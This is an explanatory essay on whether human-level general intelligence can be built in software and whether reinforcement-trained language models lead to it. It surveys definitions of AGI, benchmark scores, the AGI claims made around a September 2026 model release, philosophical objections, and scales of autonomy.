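# Whether Human-Level General Intelligence Can Be Built in Software, and Whether Reinforcement-Trained Language Models Lead to It

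## Two questions that are often confused

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Debates about AGI often confuse two questions. The first is whether any computer program could have human-level general intelligence and work without human help. The second is whether the method behind today's strongest AI systems will produce such a program. That method starts with a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

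The two questions call for different evidence. Whether any program could have human-level intelligence is a matter for mathematics, physics and the study of the brain, and a disappointing chatbot has no bearing on it. Whether language models will get there depends on data, cost and what training does to a network, and the answer could be no even if some other program would succeed. The only logical link between the questions is that if no program can have human-level intelligence, no language model can either, so a language model that had it would prove that a program can. People who are certain that AGI is possible can therefore still regard language models as a dead end, as some of the best-known researchers in the field do.

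### Four positions

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), two long-standing critics of claims about AI, argue that no machine will ever achieve AGI, because humans and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no obtainable mathematical model can capture. They treat this as a separate question from how well current models perform. Much of their essay attacks benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 software-repair benchmark problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, which found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of those flaws make models look weaker than they are, because the tests reject correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests do not show that an ability is absent, and that it would be a mistake to treat the benchmark evidence as support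 for their claim that AGI is impossible.

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think that AGI is possible but that language models will not lead to it. LeCun ran Meta's AI laboratory for 12 years. He considers LLMs useful but expects them to fall short of real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). His new company builds "world models", which are meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, left a start-up in July 2026 to open his own laboratory. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates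 that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Sutton is one of the most prominent critics of language models, but he is not a sceptic about AGI itself. At a conference in the same month, he said that it might take another five, ten or even twenty years, according to a Chinese-language report (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). The low end of that range is a short forecast.

Others, such as OpenAI, expect AGI soon and from the present method. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that when OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it said AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Such expectations are based on the record of scaling, which means training models with more computing power, more data and more weights. *AGI*, a short briefing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says that some people believe a few more years of scaling will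 be enough, while others believe AGI needs fundamentally new approaches.

Finally, some academics think AI has already reached human-level intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They reason that no human knows everything or masters every task, so general intelligence cannot require perfection or universal mastery. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, and in one test judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because few humans achieve it.

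Chen and colleagues also treat autonomy as separate from intelligence, so their yes applies only to general intelligence. Someone could accept it and still doubt that any current model can run a long project without anyone stepping in.

### The computing behind the dispute

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a person could follow without judgement, such as the schoolbook method of long division. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. He proved that a single such machine can imitate any other if it is given the other machine's table as input. That machine is a universal computer, and so is an ordinary laptop, apart from its limited memory. The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is that a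 Turing machine can compute anything an idealised human could compute by following a mechanical procedure. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion, but the many attempts to make it exact have all led to the same class of functions. For AGI, this means that the choice of conventional hardware affects speed and cost but not which functions a program can compute. Building AGI in software therefore depends on whether a suitable algorithm exists and whether anyone can find it.

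A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function σ:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. Training usually begins with random weights. A program feeds in examples, measures the error in the network's outputs, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to match. It repeats this many times, and no engineer writes the resulting rules by hand. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that even a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. As Landgrebe and Smith point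 out, this proves only that suitable weights exist. Training on a finite amount of data may never find them.

A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a huge body of existing text. This task is narrow, but doing it well can require a lot of knowledge. For example, reliably completing "the capital of Australia is" requires some geography. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, thinks text prediction is a special case among narrow tasks because a system that masters it becomes capable of an open-ended set of others.

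Reinforcement learning does not need example answers to copy. The learner has a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. The learner acts and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward it can expect. When developers train a language model this way, the model is the policy and each token it writes is an action. The reward might be 1 if a checking program confirms the answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise.

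Sutton's stance can look odd, since he helped to found reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve the language models he criticises. *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026) reports that he said in a July 2026 speech that LLMs have no goals and no reward by which to judge their own behaviour. That describes pretraining fairly, but not the reward-based training that now follows it. His objection to when models learn is harder to dismiss. Developers typically finish training a model before they release it, whereas Sutton wants a system that keeps learning from everything it does.

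An agent, in current usage, is a language model that uses tools in a loop. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The surrounding software sends the request to the model, which writes a command, such as one to open a file. The software runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model may next write a correction, then a command to run the tests, and so on until it reports that the job is finished. The model's weights normally stay the same throughout, so what the agent finds out is kept in the accumulated text and is lost when that text is discarded, unless the software saves notes.

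### Four senses of "possible"

Much of the disagreement about AGI comes from the word "possible", which people use in at least four senses.

- **Logically possible:** the idea contains no contradiction, and no theorem of logic or mathematics excludes it.
- **Physically possible:** the laws of nature allow it, whatever it would cost.
- **Practically possible:** people could build it with knowledge, data, computing power and time that they can obtain.
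- **Possible by current methods:** people could build it with the techniques now in use, improved and enlarged but not replaced.

A program is possible in principle if logic and physics both allow it, but it is feasible in practice only if people could also write it. Each sense on the list demands more than the one above it, so a program that current methods can produce is possible in every sense. A proof that physics allows a program doesn't show that anyone could ever write it.

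The main arguments about AGI concern different items on this list. Some critics dispute its logical possibility by appealing to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can prove. Some philosophers also dispute it, on the grounds that a program can shuffle symbols forever without understanding them. The best-known argument in favour, that the brain is a physical system and a computer can in principle simulate any such system, concerns physical possibility. Arguments that human behaviour is too complex to model, or that learning to reproduce it would take an impossible amount of computation, concern practical possibility. Disputes about current methods include what reinforcement learning adds to a language model, whether such a model can learn lastingly from experience, and whether gradual improvement can close the remaining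 gaps. Forecasts of a date concern practical possibility, and most people who expect AGI within a few years also assume it will come from current methods.

The wording of a claim does not always show where it belongs on the list. Landgrebe and Smith's denial of AGI, the most sweeping in the debate, is about feasibility in practice, even though they call AGI "mathematically impossible" and their thesis "modal and universal". They grant that "in-principle simulability" is compatible with their thesis, but argue that nobody could ever obtain the model that a simulation needs. To simulate a brain exactly, one would have to specify the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the environment that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. Showing that brains obey computable laws therefore does not answer their argument. An opponent needs to show that a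 good enough model can be obtained by some means other than measuring a brain, and training on data is the obvious candidate.

### Where the term AGI came from

The meaning of "AGI" has changed too. The earliest known use is in a paper about weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud feared that a fully automated military industry would set off an uncontrollable arms race. By artificial general intelligence he meant systems that at least equal the brain in complexity and speed, can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble the brain.

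Other people popularized the term. In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not love the phrase but preferred it to the alternatives. "Strong AI" already had another meaning in philosophy, and it implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed unfair to systems like the champion chess computer Deep Blue. The new name also echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

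This group stressed the word "general" in reaction to a field that had turned to single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers the term as a way of belittling everyone whose goals were narrower. Early visions of general AI included physical skills. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field, predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. But robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI then no longer involved the physical world. AGI came to mean mastering cognitive tasks, and later doing whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

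Companies shifted the term's meaning towards economics. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". METR records that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has tied it to economic growth of 10%. According to leaked documents discussed in *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026), Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Researchers, by contrast, have mostly kept to defining the term by learning and adaptation, themes that Fletcher and Vu Khan find across otherwise different academic definitions.

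The change is less of a break than it may seem. Gubrud's definition was already about replacing people in mines, factories and cockpits, and the emphasis on general learning ability came in between. Using income as the measure is new. A profit threshold depends on prices, competitors and accounting as well as on what a system can do, so the same program could count as AGI in one market and fall short in another. It also gives the parties to a contract a stake in whether a system counts as AGI. Fletcher and Vu Khan suggest that the clause between Microsoft and OpenAI may reward both companies for postponing a declaration of AGI or keeping their models' abilities vague, even if the technology doesn't change.

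## What counts as human-level general intelligence

People who disagree about whether AGI exists, or ever could, often have different definitions in mind. Some definitions are based on what a system can do, others on how well it learns, and others on what its work is worth. The human standard also varies widely, from an average adult to a well-educated adult to Albert Einstein.

### Definitions based on learning

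In 2007 Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition that researchers still cite widely. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula gives every agent a score, Υ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summing over every μ in E

The terms have the following meanings:

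- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing actions in the light of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could run in which the total reward stays between 0 and 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

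Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. A champion chess program that can do nothing else gets a very low score, because chess is only one of infinitely many environments. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to learn from its observations and rewards.

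The formula is hard to apply. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly, and AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is uncomputable too. The formula also doesn't specify what score counts as human-level. Nobody knows what a human would score, and people might not score especially well, since most of the weight falls on environments far simpler than the ones they live in.

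François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. A developer can buy almost any amount of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Very roughly:

intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new tasks mastered ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

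Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 matches and the other after 20 million. The first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, though a test of playing strength would rate them equal.

### Definitions based on performance

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, regardless of how the systems learned to do it. "Most" could mean most occupations, most tasks or most wages, and it isn't clear whether physical work counts. What counts as economically valuable also changes, because work that software does cheaply tends to lose its market value. A system could take over half of today's paid tasks, leaving people to earn their living from the other half.

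*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. It rates a system's breadth separately from its performance. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and its performance falls into one of five levels. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the top 10% and a "virtuoso" one the top 1%, while a "superhuman" system beats everyone. The paper places the chatbots of 2023 at the emerging level. The competent level is closest to what most people mean by AGI. It is more demanding than it sounds because the system is compared with people who have the skill in question, and nobody is as good as the median translator, the median accountant and the median programmer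 all at once.

Legg has since distinguished two kinds of AGI. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds have been shown to do, including rare feats such as founding a new theory in physics. The distinction explains some of the disagreement about whether AGI is near, since a system could reach the first standard years before the second.

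Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, also takes general intelligence to mean the full range of human abilities, and he has proposed a test for it. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The 1911 cutoff is fair because Einstein had by then published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, but not the equations that relate matter to the curvature of space and time.

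Success on this test would be hard to attribute to memorization, but failure might only reflect a lack of data, since far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on. Ordinary commercial models can't be tested this way because their training data already contains the answer. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed, so it tests for full AGI, not minimal AGI.

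### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose range of mental abilities, and skill in each, at least match those of a well-educated adult. It proposes a score to measure this, based on ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model behind most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and working out statistically which results rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a system that solves every task scores 100% and counts as AGI.

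Many of the tasks are easy for people. They include predicting what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, recalling the gist of a film and keeping to a musical beat. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, because they wanted to measure human-level AI and not the ability to run an economy. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, the following scores out of 10:

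| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Adding up the scores lets a strength in one ability make up for a complete absence of another. GPT-5's total suggests that it was more than halfway to AGI, even though it scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things from recent experience and keep them. That zero lowers its total by only ten points, but an employee who forgot every day's work overnight would be far more limited than a ten-point loss suggests.

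A geometric mean penalizes low scores more than an ordinary average does. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. Without the memory score, GPT-5's other nine scores have an ordinary average of 63% and a geometric mean of 58%, so its low geometric mean across all ten comes almost entirely from one ability. If its memory score rose from 0 to 3 out of 10, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54%.

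Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise. The ordinary, geometric and harmonic means all belong to one family of averages, which a number p controls:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Each s is one of the ten scores, as a fraction of 1. The result is the ordinary average when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more, when p is −1. Fourati averages the results for values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

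These figures depend on some arbitrary choices. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16%. Replacing it with one thousandth would give about 31% from the same test results. The measure is also severe: a system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get just under 40%. Fourati argues that this is right, because human abilities depend on one another and the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. That is plausible for memory but not for every ability on the list. A deaf mathematician might score zero for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Averaging hides gaps, and some gaps matter much more than others. Neither equal weights nor a stricter formula can identify which ones.

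The choice of average doesn't affect which systems count as AGI, because every average in Fourati's family reaches 100% only when all ten scores are perfect. The dispute is about how to measure progress toward AGI. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% doesn't show how models from late 2026 would score.

*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) introduced a newer framework from Google DeepMind in March 2026. It also has ten abilities, but it leaves out mathematics, general knowledge and speed as separate items and includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking). Testers would give an AI system tasks that its developers have kept out of its training data, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and see where the system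 falls in the human range for each ability. The result is a profile, which avoids the problem of averaging. In March, however, DeepMind thought good tests were scarcest for half of the abilities: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions (such as planning and self-control) and social cognition. It offered $200,000 in prizes to people who could design some.

Both frameworks take their lists of abilities from the study of human minds, which may be a mistake. Short tests work on people because someone who does well on one task will probably do well on similar ones. Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that AI systems break this pattern, doing superbly on some problems and failing on others that seem much the same to a person. She adds that tests for humans are designed for test-takers who have not memorised large parts of the internet. A system could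 therefore earn full marks on a sample of tasks and still lack the broad ability that those marks would indicate in a person. DeepMind's use of unseen tasks addresses memorisation but not this uneven performance.

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended his remarks at a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post congratulating OpenAI.

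Brockman's claim was less definite than the slogan. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that at the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he predicted that most people would place the threshold around this model, perhaps at the one before or after it.

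The agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI reached in October 2025 required an expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. By the time Astra was released, that requirement was gone, and Brockman could speak of an AGI era without anyone having to test the claim.

Huang gave no definition either. His full post, reproduced in Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), is mostly about hardware. He wrote that Astra trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that another 400,000 were about to come online. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had already declared AGI once that year, when he pointed to the popularity of AI agents. Huang's financial interest in the claim doesn't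 make it false, but he gave almost no argument for it.

In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, the AGI Society points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. The Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, tried to supply a standard by comparing Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades.

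The evidence for Astra was strong but uneven. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles inspired by Chollet's definition, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around it. The test's publisher warns that even a near-perfect score does not prove AGI.

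Many of the older tests have not yet been tried on Astra. The Society cites results from earlier GPT models, not Astra, for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. Other tests on the Society's list require a body. In the coffee test, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A software system fails this test by default, but that matters only if the definition of AGI includes physical skill.

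The Society also includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, agreed on. They regard success at eight or more as strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general. Seven of the tasks are following the plot of a new film, following the plot of a new novel, learning a new video game within hours, writing biographies without invented facts, writing legal briefs without invented facts, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three are producing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Passing therefore requires at least one achievement that very few people ever manage, and a system could reach Legg's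 minimal AGI without passing.

Another difficulty the Society raises is which system is being tested, because abilities spread across several systems do not all belong to Astra. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Outside experts had not finished examining the proof when the Society published its comparison. The distinction between systems matters less for whether AGI is possible, because if two programs together have an ability, a developer can put both into one larger program.

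### The argument that AI is already generally intelligent

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks reached a similar conclusion to Huang's seven months earlier, but they gave a definition and an argument. Their *Nature* article of February 2026 starts from the common informal definition that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It needs breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think clear cases are enough to work with. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, their examples are humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite superhuman arithmetic.

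Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines' intelligence as we judge people's, by inference to the best explanation. This means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence, as a doctor does in diagnosing measles from a rash. We infer that other people are intelligent from what they say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and no single test decides the matter. Language models now converse well and solve expert problems in many fields, which is more evidence than we usually have about a person we have just met. Chen and colleagues conclude that if general intelligence is the best explanation for the person's behavior, it is also the best explanation for the machine's.

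Chen and colleagues then answer a series of objections, including the objection that intelligence needs a body. They reply that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence. In the comments at Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that Hawking did have a body and acted through it, and that the usual reason for requiring one is the need to adapt to feedback from the world. This is a better version of the objection, but adapting to feedback does not require a biological body. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is also doing it, though in a much narrower world than Hawking's. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent, because they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss one of those abilities as an "anthropocentric"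 requirement. They could avoid the inconsistency by leaving motor skills out of the definition, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

Another objection is that language models need far more examples than a child does. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess skill, but it assumes that intelligence is about skill rather than learning. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent, so the reply cannot persuade anyone who accepts that definition.

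Critics also point to "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce with confidence. Chen and colleagues respond that people have false memories and biases too. The philosopher Elisa Freschi replies that the models make different kinds of mistakes from ours, and another commenter adds that a human professor can usually tell you which of their answers might be wrong. The commenter's point is more damaging, because knowing the limits of one's own knowledge is part of metacognition, which is on DeepMind's list. Researchers can also measure this ability, and developers can improve it. Different mistakes would show only that the machine's intelligence is unlike ours, which Chen and colleagues accept. According to Johnson, they write of an "alien" intelligence.

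### Is behaviour enough?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that intelligence cannot be just a matter of behaviour. In principle, a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, could pass any test taken through a keyboard, but no one would call the table intelligent. Maudlin accepts that we infer other people's intelligence as the best explanation of what they do, but says this inference must use everything we know. We know that other people have brains like ours and grew up as we did, and that engineers built language models to produce human-like text. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that someone has been making convincing imitations.

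The look-up table shows that behaviour cannot guarantee intelligence, but this is less of a problem for an inference to the best explanation, which never offered a guarantee. A table that covered every message of 1,000 characters in a 30-symbol alphabet would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries, while the visible universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a language model's answers cannot come from such a table. Maudlin grants that the table is too big to exist and replies that language models now show that an unintelligent system can be much smaller. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His demand to consider how a system works is fair, but evidence about what happens inside a model could support the case for intelligence as well as weaken it.

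In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Feser (2026) argues that defining intelligence by cognitive tasks is circular if a "cognitive" task just means one that needs intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad to separate intelligence from imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would include fool's gold. He refuses to weigh explanations at all, because he thinks we already know that computers can only simulate intelligence, in the same way we know that a stage magician's methods can only simulate magic, however good the show.

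A list of tasks, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues drew up, would remove the circularity. The comparison with magic is much weaker, because it works only if computation cannot produce intelligence, which is what Feser needs to prove. His reason is a version of an old argument that programs handle symbols without understanding their meaning. If the argument succeeds, it rules out intelligence in every possible program, not just today's models. But it would not change the answers to most practical questions, because a system that only simulated intelligence but could do any office job would have the same effect on office workers as a truly intelligent one.

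Marcus objects on different grounds in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. They accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI, which they say used to be flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Success on well-known tests is a poor substitute, they argue, because developers can train their models for the tests. Their best evidence is a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. This counts against the models whatever their inner workings, so Chen and colleagues have to take it into account under their own method.

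Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but companies can be slow to adopt even a very capable technology. They also dismiss the models' early mathematical proofs as recombinations of known techniques, applied to problems that sometimes remained unsolved only because few people had tried them. A correct proof for the Navier–Stokes problem would be harder to dismiss this way, because mathematicians have worked on it for decades.

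One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thinks comparing language models with people unfairly favours the models, because they use far more data, memory and energy than any person. The commenter likens praising their results to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. This is Chollet's objection with energy added to the resources counted. It matters much more for understanding intelligence than for knowing what the systems can do.

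A more basic doubt is whether "human-level intelligence" is a single thing. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post on the article, describes it as a tangle of related abilities and so answers the question in the article's title with both yes and no. Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. If human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities, the answer depends on which ones someone treats as essential, and the useful question is which definitions current systems meet.

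### Which definitions current systems meet

| Definition or test | Standard | Systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Untested: no exact calculation is possible and there is no human threshold |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | Partly tested: strong results on new puzzles, which do not by themselves prove AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Not shown: results on computer tasks are uneven |
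| DeepMind's levels | Median skilled adult on a wide range of tasks, for "competent" AGI | At least "emerging"; "competent" is untested across the full range |
| Legg's minimal AGI | What people can typically do | Disputed: strong in most academic subjects, weaker in lasting learning |
| Legg's full AGI and Hassabis's 1911 test | The best that human minds have done | Not shown; models that have read modern physics cannot take the 1911 test |
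| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten abilities | GPT-5 failed with 57%; newer models need new scores |
| Burnell and Kelly | Position in the human range for ten abilities | Largely untested, with good tests scarce for five abilities in March 2026 |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten difficult tasks | Not shown; a pass needs at least one prize-worthy work |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual human's | Met, if behaviour is good evidence of intelligence |

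Current systems do best when the standard is an individual person's performance on intellectual tasks. They do worse, or lack results, when the definition also includes lasting learning, reliable work across a wide range of jobs, or the greatest human achievements. Huang's statement is therefore defensible under the definition Chen and colleagues use, but unsupported under the one in OpenAI's charter.

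If a system meets a definition of AGI, then AGI of that kind is possible. Anyone who accepts Chen and colleagues' definition and evidence must therefore reject Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence, unless the two sides mean different things by the term. But Chen and colleagues compare language models to the oracle at Delphi, which acted only when someone asked it a question, and a program that works without human help has to do more than that.

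## What full autonomy and being software add to the definition

Capability is what a system can do once someone has given it a task. Autonomy is how much of the surrounding work it can also do. An AI system may prove a hard theorem and still depend on people for most of what a research project involves. People can help it in at least six ways:

- choosing the problem, which includes judging that it is worth solving and might be solvable
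- framing it, by stating exactly what would count as a solution
- supplying tools, data and permissions
- steering, by suggesting an approach or noticing that the current one has failed
- checking the result
- deciding what to do with the result, such as publishing it or starting again

Human workers get this kind of help too. Employers choose employees' projects, and editors check what authors write. Full autonomy should therefore require only that the system could choose, carry out, check and correct its own work over long periods if nobody stepped in, not that it never receives help. Electricity and spare parts don't count as help, since people also depend on farmers and power stations.

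### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others, has a scale for autonomy alongside its capability levels. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likens the paper's approach to the engineering standard that grades cars by how much of the driving they do themselves. The autonomy levels are as follows, with the capability that Morris and colleagues think would make each one likely:

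| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability that makes it likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals and agree on goals | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
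| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does some parts | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | Virtuoso or superhuman AGI |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that none of the capability levels requires autonomy. A system could be a competent AGI even if it did nothing until someone typed a request. More capability makes more autonomy possible, but users may still prefer less of it. For example, a doctor might want only a second opinion from a system that could run the whole consultation.

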